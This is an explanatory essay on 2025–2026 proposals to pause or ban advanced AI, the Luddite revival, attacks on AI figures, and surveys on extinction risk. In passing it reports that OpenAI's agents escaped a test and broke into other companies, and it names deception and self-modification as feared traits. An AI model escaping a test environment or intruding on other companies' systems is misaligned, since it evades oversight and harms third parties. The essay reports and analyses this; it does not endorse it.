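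A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that AI might bring "a dramatically better future", but that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Companies and governments could grant the whole request without delaying any model, so the letter needs no condition for ending a slowdown.

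Amodei asked for more in two essays. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He did not mean halting the training of new models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he outlined a law, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model, give independent evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

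Amodei compares this waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would have little effect while companies need many months to build each new model, but a large effect if AI systems could produce their own successors in a week. A 60-day wait would limit a series of models, each helping to build the next, to about six a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four.

Amodei's fear of being overtaken limits the plan. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed progress for its full length, two to six waits would use up that lead. He therefore also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

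David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same case in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that only established companies can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. He adds that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

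Amodei opposes two provisions that a company seeking protection would normally want in a federal law: overriding stricter state laws and shielding the company from lawsuits. The waiting period would also restrict the leading companies most, including his own. However, inspections and audits usually burden big companies less than small ones, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Regulatory capture would in any case be nearly the opposite of Luddism, because a company that hopes to corner a technology does not want to eliminate it.

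Other critics think the plan is much too weak. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A worldwide agreement would remove only his worry about authoritarian states. Someone who would still refuse to pause under such an agreement disagrees with the campaigners mainly about AI itself rather than about China.

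### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

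The statement would prohibit only superintelligence, and its preface welcomes AI tools that might bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Its reasons for the prohibition include economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, as well as extinction. These broader concerns affect how the prohibition could end, because one condition for lifting it is public support, which is not directly about safety. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be harmless, voters could keep it banned because it would take their jobs. Supporters of the statement can defend this as democratic, since superintelligence would change everyone's life. But a signatory who fears only extinction has agreed to a prohibition that might continue even after they no longer fear it.

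### The answer of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a treaty requiring governments to gather the most powerful AI chips into data centres that international observers can monitor, so that nobody uses them to train or run more capable systems. They suggest a low limit on how many chips anyone may own without monitoring, such as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built a secret data centre and refused to stop, they think other countries should destroy it.

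*Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It advocates nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), enhancing human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. It says people who understand the dangers of a mad invention should be free to risk their own lives on it. It also accepts some harm to bystanders, saying that London's coal smoke caused a lot of lung cancer but that the world was better off once it had industrialised.

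The coal example is better evidence than the list because it shows that they will defend a technology that killed people who had not agreed to the risk, which most critics of industrial society and many ordinary environmentalists would not do. They make an exception of AI because of the "scope" of the gamble, which puts the whole human species at stake in a field they call "woefully immature".

Their answer rebuts the charge that they dislike technology, but it does not show that their remedy is narrow. A limit on chips applies whatever the chips are used for, and a ban on publishing efficient methods would include methods that also make medical systems cheaper to run. They could reply that existing systems would keep running in the monitored data centres, but a hospital that wanted a better general-purpose model than the existing ones would have to do without it.

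Contributors to AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, make a similar argument. They say many people who fear future AI use today's AI heavily, and compare them to early humans who cooked over small fires but were wary of burning down the forest. They write that the proposed pauses would apply only to the most advanced AI. One contributor concedes that some supporters of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, are "anti-technology" in that the mood appeals to them, and that its organisers designed the coalition to be as inclusive as possible.

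A coalition of this kind can win votes that people worried about extinction could not win alone. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits AI safety groups with much of the work, but calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. One of the deciding senators had been ready to compromise until she learned that laws on child safety and the use of performers' likenesses might not survive. Such allies may also shape the demands of campaigners who depend on them.

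### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping bill in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that either exceeds human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. This final definition is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. But the ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six characteristics listed in the bill include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by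 Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a new act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence.

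Sanders gave extinction as his main reason, but he also spoke of dangers to democracy and the financial system, and of "oligarchs" who write their own rules. When reporters asked about alarmism, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports support from a few people in the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path.

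Sanders's record on other technologies is mixed. In his 2020 presidential campaign, he proposed to build no new nuclear power stations and to stop renewing the licences of old ones. He has also campaigned for labels on genetically modified food, but he has backed solar power and public spending on medical research. He and Yudkowsky would both ban superintelligence, but they disagree about nuclear energy, whose opponents are often called Luddites.

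### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the most specific case against the bill. Reason concludes that the bill would make today's leading AI illegal, because nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the banned traits. One of these is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Early in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Another banned trait is the ability to break into computers. The bill's sponsors assert in their own press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that existing models can automate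 AI research and break into computers. The bill would punish recklessness as well as intent.

This is right if current AI is as the sponsors describe it. It also makes the bill inconsistent, because the pause leaves released systems in use while the ban on precursors would forbid anyone to possess many of them. Casar said he wanted an immediate halt to some dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people, so the inconsistency is not simply a drafting error.

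The sponsors might answer that companies could keep their systems and remove the dangerous abilities under the new department's supervision. This may work for some abilities, such as knowledge of how to make a plague, which a company can try to remove. But a model that automates AI research does so largely by writing and testing software, so removing that ability would also remove one of the main things customers pay for. Deception is even harder to address, because far weaker systems can also mislead people, so a strict reading of the clause might cover models well below the most advanced.

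Reason also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is much weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons before anyone uses them, and few people think governments should wait for an epidemic. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) prefers enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. Those laws work by punishing someone afterwards, so they would be no use after an extinction.

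Raus's better argument is that there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a ban would stop companies from improving their models at all. Prison terms make this more plausible, because engineers who cannot tell what is banned, and could be jailed for recklessly breaking the ban, will avoid anything that might fall under it. The sponsors could reduce the problem by having the department publish tests in advance, much as it would set the computing threshold every year.

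The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which gave Musk and Hawking its Luddite Award, opposed the bill too. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, warned that China was unlikely to follow an American halt. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the AI industry, as calling a "permanent, unilateral ban" on research into superhuman AI too broad, although he found parts of the bill defensible. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect without them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in such agreements. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to have thought the word was a better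 name for AI in general. China rejected Amodei's milder plan.

### Taking the risks seriously without a halt

Some researchers reject the campaigners' forecast but still see a need for change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this automation would lead to superintelligence, because they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and how well it does on open-ended ones. They expect the pace at which people and organisations change to matter more than what AI can do. They want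 institutions to reform, and they think society has neglected its resilience, meaning its ability to absorb attacks and accidents.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, there is time to adapt, and a halt would achieve little. The escape of OpenAI's agents is a problem for this view, because the agents broke into other companies during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Organisations' slowness to adopt AI therefore gave no protection. But the break-ins did limited damage, and the three researchers recommend better-defended networks. Such defences would help against a series of damaging attacks, but not against a machine that could defeat all of them at once. The three disagree with Yudkowsky about whether anyone will build such a machine, and neither side's view depends on how much they like technology.

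### Halts that might never end

| Proposal | Target | Ground | Remedy | Exit condition | Record on other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Automated AI development | Risks may outrun security and oversight | Develop the means to slow down | None needed | Signatories work for AI companies |
| Amodei's plan | The most advanced models, above all those that build successors | Loss of control, misuse | Testing, power to block models, a 60 to 90 day wait | The wait runs out, unless an agency extends it | Runs an AI company |
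| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Extinction; loss of work, freedom and dignity | Prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Varies widely among signatories |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI more capable than today's | Extinction | Treaty, monitored chips, limits on research | A mature field, with no stated test | Champion nuclear energy and human challenge trials |
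| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence and its precursors; for now, all very large systems | Extinction; the power of AI companies | Ban, pause, then federal approval | Pause: a staffed department with rules. Ban: none | Sanders opposes nuclear power, backs solar |

Critics of a halt often suspect that it would never end. If work could resume only after someone showed that superintelligence is safe, the halt would be permanent, whatever its supporters called it, because no one could show this without building a system to test. An engineer would then have no reason to care that the supporters would have welcomed a safe machine.

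This argument does not apply to the employees' letter, and it applies to Amodei's plan only if an agency could extend the wait repeatedly, which a law could prevent by capping extensions. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has a condition that the government can meet but AI developers cannot. If Congress refused the money or a president left posts empty, the pause would continue even if every laboratory had perfect safety methods.

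The Statement on Superintelligence is a closer case. Its signatories ask for agreement among scientists rather than proof, and scientists often agree about things they cannot prove, as the biologists at Asilomar did when they ended their pause. Whether evidence could lift the prohibition depends largely on how broad the consensus must be, and the statement does not give a figure. If 15 per cent of specialists would object whatever the evidence showed, no discovery could lift the prohibition under a rule requiring 90 per cent to agree, but good evidence could if the rule required only 75 per cent.

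Researchers could collect some of that evidence without building a superintelligence. They could check whether their control methods keep working as systems become more capable, and whether they can predict how the next system will behave before they train it. A long run of correct predictions should persuade some doubters. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to a machine more intelligent than the people testing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no second chance after a failure at that point. They have called the field immature, which implies that it might mature, but they give no test for whether it has. Their halt is the most open to the argument. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no exit condition to examine, since its sponsors openly call it permanent.

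People can support a permanent ban on one technology without rejecting technology in general, but giving up superintelligence would be a much bigger sacrifice than giving up germ weapons. Proponents of superintelligence expect it to cure diseases and make discoveries in every science. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to show that the danger outweighs these expected benefits, and their enthusiasm for reactors or vaccines is not evidence that it does.

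Companies that keep building AI may not recognize danger in time to stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would find this out in time. If the only convincing evidence of danger were a catastrophe, the promise would never take effect. A halt has a similar problem, because it would never end if the only convincing evidence of safety were a superintelligence that had already run without harm.

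## The Luddite revival and violence against AI targets, 2025 to 2026

Most people who want to ban superintelligence deny being Luddites, but in 2025 and 2026 other people took up the name with pride. These new Luddites object to AI mainly because of its effects on jobs, attention and political power, and they seldom mention extinction. Some critics of the industry think warnings of extinction help AI companies. Still, the new Luddites and the people who want to ban superintelligence often want to stop the same things. Two attacks in April 2026 raised the question of whether campaigns like theirs encourage violence.

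### Who accepts the name

Brian Merchant, whose history of the machine-breakers helped revive the name, told NPR that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people". He thinks a Luddite asks how a technology will change the way people live and work, not just whether it will make somebody a lot of money. A Luddite in this sense could approve of a new machine. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses his view that AI is less a technological revolution than the latest instance of an old struggle, in which bosses use new machines to weaken their workers' position.

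Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) draws on Merchant's history. It argues that companies have drawn ordinary people into a race to build AI without their consent, and it urges journalists to stop repeating the industry's claim that the outcome is inevitable. It calls for rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. It accepts that developers also need safety rules, but it treats who will hold power as the more important question and does not mention extinction.

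The Summer of Ludd, a festival of free events in New York from 28 June to 5 July 2026, was much less solemn. According to the Brooklyn Eagle, the organisers stayed anonymous and spoke through a handmade puppet, and much of the audience was young. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes about a hundred people in gnome hats who marched to Washington Square Park to put Sam Altman on mock trial. Witnesses accused his company of training AI on artists' work, causing psychosis in users and worsening climate change, but the article mentions no accusation that it endangered the human race. The crowd found him guilty and stamped on a giant cardboard phone.

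These Luddites reject more technology than Merchant does, but far from all of it. The festival's programme, for example, included a class on internet piracy. Organisers said they wanted to build social lives that do not depend on big technology companies. A more sceptical reporter from The Free Press saw people on their phones at the festival's Luddite Conference and found that nobody seemed sure what should be done about technology.

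Leaving the platforms is a reasonable remedy for someone concerned about their own attention. It does little for an illustrator who loses work to AI, and nothing about the climate. Addressing those complaints, like addressing the fear of extinction, requires rules that bind other people.

Some people still treat "Luddite" as an insult. In a speech to graduating students in May 2026, Senator Chris Murphy attacked technology companies for valuing efficiency over happiness, then told his audience, "I'm not a Luddite". Salon quoted this as evidence of how well two centuries of ridicule had worked. Bill Joy had denied being a Luddite in almost the same words in 2000.

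### Where extinction appears among their reasons

These texts rarely mention extinction, but they mention catastrophe more often. According to the programme of the Luddite Conference, as listed in Thought Gallery's *The Luddite Conference*, big technology companies had brought people to an "existentially threatening moment". The questions that followed were about Silicon Valley's links to the Pentagon and the social and political consequences of AI.

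The writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor share much of the new Luddites' politics. In Prospect's *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, Klein lists AI with nuclear weapons and climate change among "real planetary-scale risks". Their book *End Times Fascism* is mainly about powerful people who take disaster for granted and plan to survive it. Taylor told The Irish Times' *Naomi Klein* (2026) that some of these people expect to live on in bunkers, on Mars or as uploads in a computer, and would rather make the disaster worse than stop it. Klein and Taylor are criticizing people who have given up on preventing a catastrophe here, not people who warn of one.

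### Opposition to data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have given critics of the industry specific projects to try to stop. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* explains that they draw power from the shared grid, which raises residents' bills, and use a lot of water. In the spring of 2026, the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson spoke at a planning meeting in favour of a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, saying it would support about 300 construction jobs over three years. The crowd booed him and most of the room stood up in disapproval, but the planning commission approved the project.

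Air pollution is another complaint. WVIA's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas* (2026) repeats Klein and Taylor's account of Boxtown, a mostly Black, working-class part of Memphis with high rates of asthma. They write that nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, rose 79 per cent within months after Elon Musk put a supercomputer there.

In June 2026 New York moved closer to a law that would pause construction of new data centres, NPR reported. By November data centres were an important enough issue that Merchant's podcast, Blood in the Machine (2026), described the American elections as "data-centered".

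Someone who opposes a data centre in their own neighbourhood, like the campaigner who wanted one unsafe bridge closed, objects to a particular building, often for reasons an engineer could address with a separate power supply or a cooling system that reuses its water. A statewide pause on new data centres is broader, but it still lets people use every computer already running.

Some people who fear extinction from AI welcome local refusals of data centres, because enough refusals could slow AI development. One state's refusal would slow it very little. If a state that would have hosted 5 per cent of the country's new data centres blocked them, and developers moved nine in ten of those projects elsewhere, national construction would fall by 0.5 per cent. Residents who objected to having the data centres nearby would get everything they asked for, while the development of superintelligence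 would continue almost as before.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

People who fear extinction from AI think it is becoming enormously capable, which many of the industry's other critics doubt. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens an interview with Merchant by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". On this view, AI does harm without coming close to superintelligence. An employer can use a mediocre system to cut pay, just as the hosiers of Nottingham used wide frames to make shoddy stockings.

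Emily Bender, the linguist who had complained in 2023 that talk of doom flatters AI companies, developed the point with the sociologist Alex Hanna in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They group the industry's boosters with the people who predict doom, because both assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The journalist Morgan Sung made a similar connection when she opened a KQED podcast episode on "the AI hype machine" with p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. In the title of a podcast episode recorded in May, Bender and Hanna (2026) mock Bernie Sanders for taking up the risk of extinction.

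Critics complain that warnings of extinction attract investors by making the product sound powerful, and that the warnings distract politicians from people AI is already harming.

Campaigners usually answer the first complaint by pointing out that companies do not normally advertise a product by saying it may kill the customer. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Campaigners also point out that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI existed. Investors do not act as though such warnings are good for business, either. In August 2025, Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

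This reply works well for Hinton and less well for the heads of AI companies. They gave up nothing by signing a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, and a company can hint that its product is frighteningly powerful while paying lobbyists to defeat any law that would restrain it. But a suspect motive does not make a warning false. If it did, we might also have to discount the Brookings essay, because Google and Microsoft give money to Brookings. The idea that the danger is mainly a sales pitch also became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into other companies.

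The second complaint is partly about dividing limited attention, since a senator's staff can write only so many bills. However, laws that restrict AI companies to address one problem often help with another. Inspectors who check whether a model can design a biological weapon could also find out what data the company trained it on.

### Whether to join forces

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to ally with people who dislike AI for other reasons. PauseAI's organisers wanted a broad coalition, and they have a strong practical argument. Voters who worry about their children, jobs or electricity bills greatly outnumber those who have thought much about superintelligence, and legislators count a vote for a pause the same way whatever the reason for it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 showed that such an alliance could influence legislation.

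One argument against it is about honesty. Andy Masley ran a Washington group in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on extinction risk. In 2025 he published long criticisms of claims that AI uses alarming amounts of water, because he thought many of the figures were misleading. A campaigner who agrees with him can't honestly repeat the water argument, and doing so anyway may lose them the trust of the scientists and officials they need to persuade about extinction risk.

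Another difficulty is that different things would satisfy different allies. The table describes one typical member of each group, although many people have more than one of these worries.

| What happens | Neighbour worried about bills and water | Worker worried about their job | Campaigner worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds its data centre in another state | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
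| The data centre stays, with its own power supply and recycled water | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Staff win a veto over AI in their workplace | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Researchers show that superintelligence would be safe | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

A company that wants to break up the alliance can therefore make the cheapest of these concessions and wait for some members to leave. This tactic threatens extinction campaigners most because their demands would cost the companies most. They would also be the first to leave if the danger turned out to be small, which gives the other members a reason not to rely on them.

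Campaigners who protest against every data centre, for any reason that attracts supporters, also make the charge of Luddism easier to believe. Sanders has already combined opposition to data centres with opposition to superintelligence. In December 2025 he called for a national halt to new data centres, and nine months later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### The attacks of April 2026

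According to an FBI affidavit (Villalobos, 2026, *Criminal Complaint*), a man threw a lit petrol bomb at two neighbouring San Francisco houses at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. The affidavit names neither the houses' owner nor his company, but Altman and OpenAI confirmed that they were the targets. At about 5 a.m. the man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found him carrying incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

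He was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second, whose title referred to "our impending extinction", discussed the danger that AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

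Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his public defender said in May that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures to address the danger of AI" and that a mental health crisis explained what he did. In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The document is good evidence that its writer feared extinction, but a person with that fear can also be severely ill, and neither fact establishes how much the other contributed.

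The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the local US attorney saying he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim to change public policy or coerce officials. The release also notes that Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent.

The other attack took place in Indianapolis, a few days after the planning meeting. Someone fired 13 shots at Ron Gibson's front door after midnight and left a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but did not hit them. Police called the shooting targeted, but had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported it. The note did not mention extinction, jobs, electricity bills or any other reason for opposing data centers.

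### How researchers separate campaigners from extremists

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns against confusing violent extremism with wider scepticism about technology. It treats groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern, and says they do not necessarily lead to radicalism. It places Anti-Tech Revolution further from the mainstream. That group, which shares its name with Kaczynski's 2016 book, wants to dismantle the whole technological system, but by legal and non-violent means. The institute thinks governments should isolate and condemn people who use violence, while taking the others' grievances seriously.

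This classification depends on what people do, not on how much technology they reject. Anti-Tech Revolution wants to abolish far more technology than PauseAI does, yet neither is violent. Beliefs about technology therefore poorly predict who is dangerous. The person who wrote the document in San Francisco feared extinction from AI, while the men who sent bombs to Mexican nanotechnologists in 2011 rejected civilisation.

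Protest can also be unlawful without being violent. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which hurt no one. Sabotage is harder to classify. Brown's *They've Come to 'Free the iPad Babies'* describes a protest in New York in September 2025 where a member of a Luddite group smashed an iPhone with a rock, which was theatre. Hayes also mentions the destruction of Flock cameras, which read number plates, and this is much closer to what the original machine-breakers did. Policymakers who treat breaking cameras and attempted murder as the same kind of extremism will misjudge at least one of them.

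### What might push people to violence

After the attack, Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in the headline of a profile, using a common nickname for people who expect AI to cause human extinction. One argument holds that warnings of extinction lead to violence because a person who sincerely believes a company is about to kill everyone may see attacking it as self-defence. On this argument, a campaigner who says that everyone will die gives listeners that belief.

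Altman made a milder version of this argument. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that he suggested a critical *New Yorker* profile published that week may have played a part. The federal complaint does not mention the profile. Altman also wrote that fear of AI "is justified", and Local News Matters reported that he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Asking them to stop mentioning extinction would have been inconsistent, because he had signed the 2023 statement about it.

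Very few people who hear such warnings become violent. If one in a thousand of the 100,000 people who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence had turned to violence, there would have been about a hundred attackers. A single attacker can still kill someone, so campaigners have good reason to be careful about how they describe opponents, and especially about publishing home addresses. Taking such care does not require anyone who believes in the danger to keep quiet about it.

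Other people blame the industry's language. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. The Lowy Institute's comparison with the original Luddites gives this some support, since many Luddites tried to negotiate before they broke machines. Without a suspect, nobody can say whether the Indianapolis shooting is another example. It came just after officials approved a project that most people in the room opposed, but the vote may have had nothing to do with it.

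The two explanations are compatible. Warnings may convince someone that AI will kill everyone, and talk of inevitability may convince them that no lawful action can stop it. Someone who holds both beliefs is in a much more dangerous state of mind than someone who thinks a treaty could prevent the disaster and so has every reason to campaign for one. So far, though, the evidence for either explanation consists of expert opinion, historical comparison and a handful of cases.

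Yudkowsky has repeatedly argued that violence by individuals would not stop AI. If someone killed the head of one company, his deputy would take over and its competitors would carry on, while the public would lose sympathy for the treaty that might have worked. He and Soares would let governments destroy a secret data centre, but this is consistent with opposing violence by individuals, since most people accept that a state may enforce a law by force when a private citizen may not. A careless reader could still miss that they would allow only governments to use force.

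Campaign groups have also distanced themselves from violence. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighbourhood group that opposed the Indianapolis data centre, condemned the shooting and denied any connection with the note. In November 2025, before any violence had occurred at an AI company, Stop AI expelled one of its founders, saying that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It also told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

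## What surveys show about people who fear extinction from AI

Campaigners and attackers are a small and unusual part of the public that worries about AI. Surveys reach many more people. If fear of extinction were just dislike of technology, people who have it should expect little good from AI and be unenthusiastic about other technologies too. Researchers have collected useful evidence on what these people expect from AI, but much less on how they view other technologies.

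### Researchers who expected AI to go well and still feared extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, so its results are dated. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

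Of these researchers, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among those optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 per cent of the whole sample. About 33 in every 100 researchers were therefore optimists who also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Thought good outcomes more likely than bad | Did not | Total |
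|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent or more | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Less than 5 per cent | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the 58 researchers who took the risk of extinction seriously, 33 expected AI to turn out well on balance. So fear of extinction can't simply be a low opinion of AI, at least among the people who build it. But the two attitudes are somewhat related, since optimists made up a much larger share of the researchers who put the risk below 5 per cent (35 of 42). Part of this link is arithmetic, because any probability a researcher gave to extinction couldn't also go to a good outcome. Anyone who put the chance of extinction above 50 per cent would automatically count as a pessimist.

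The researchers also said what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity. A slower pace was the choice of 35 per cent, while 27 per cent chose the current pace and 39 per cent a faster one. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace gave extinction at least a 5 per cent chance, another 23 per cent of the researchers gave it at least that chance and did not choose a slower pace.

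Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median answer on extinction was also 5 per cent among people who had hardly thought about the subject. That is a good reply, but other complaints are harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Grace concedes that it is unclear what disasters people had in mind. Some of her questions also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a person may fear being ruled by machines, or by the companies that own them, without expecting anyone to die.

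Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Her organisation, AI Impacts, still had not listed them on its blog in May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts, though not of extinction. It regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with forecasters who have strong records. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits next. If it matches each person's answers on harms and benefits, it can test whether the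 pattern of 2023 still holds.

### Tools and agents

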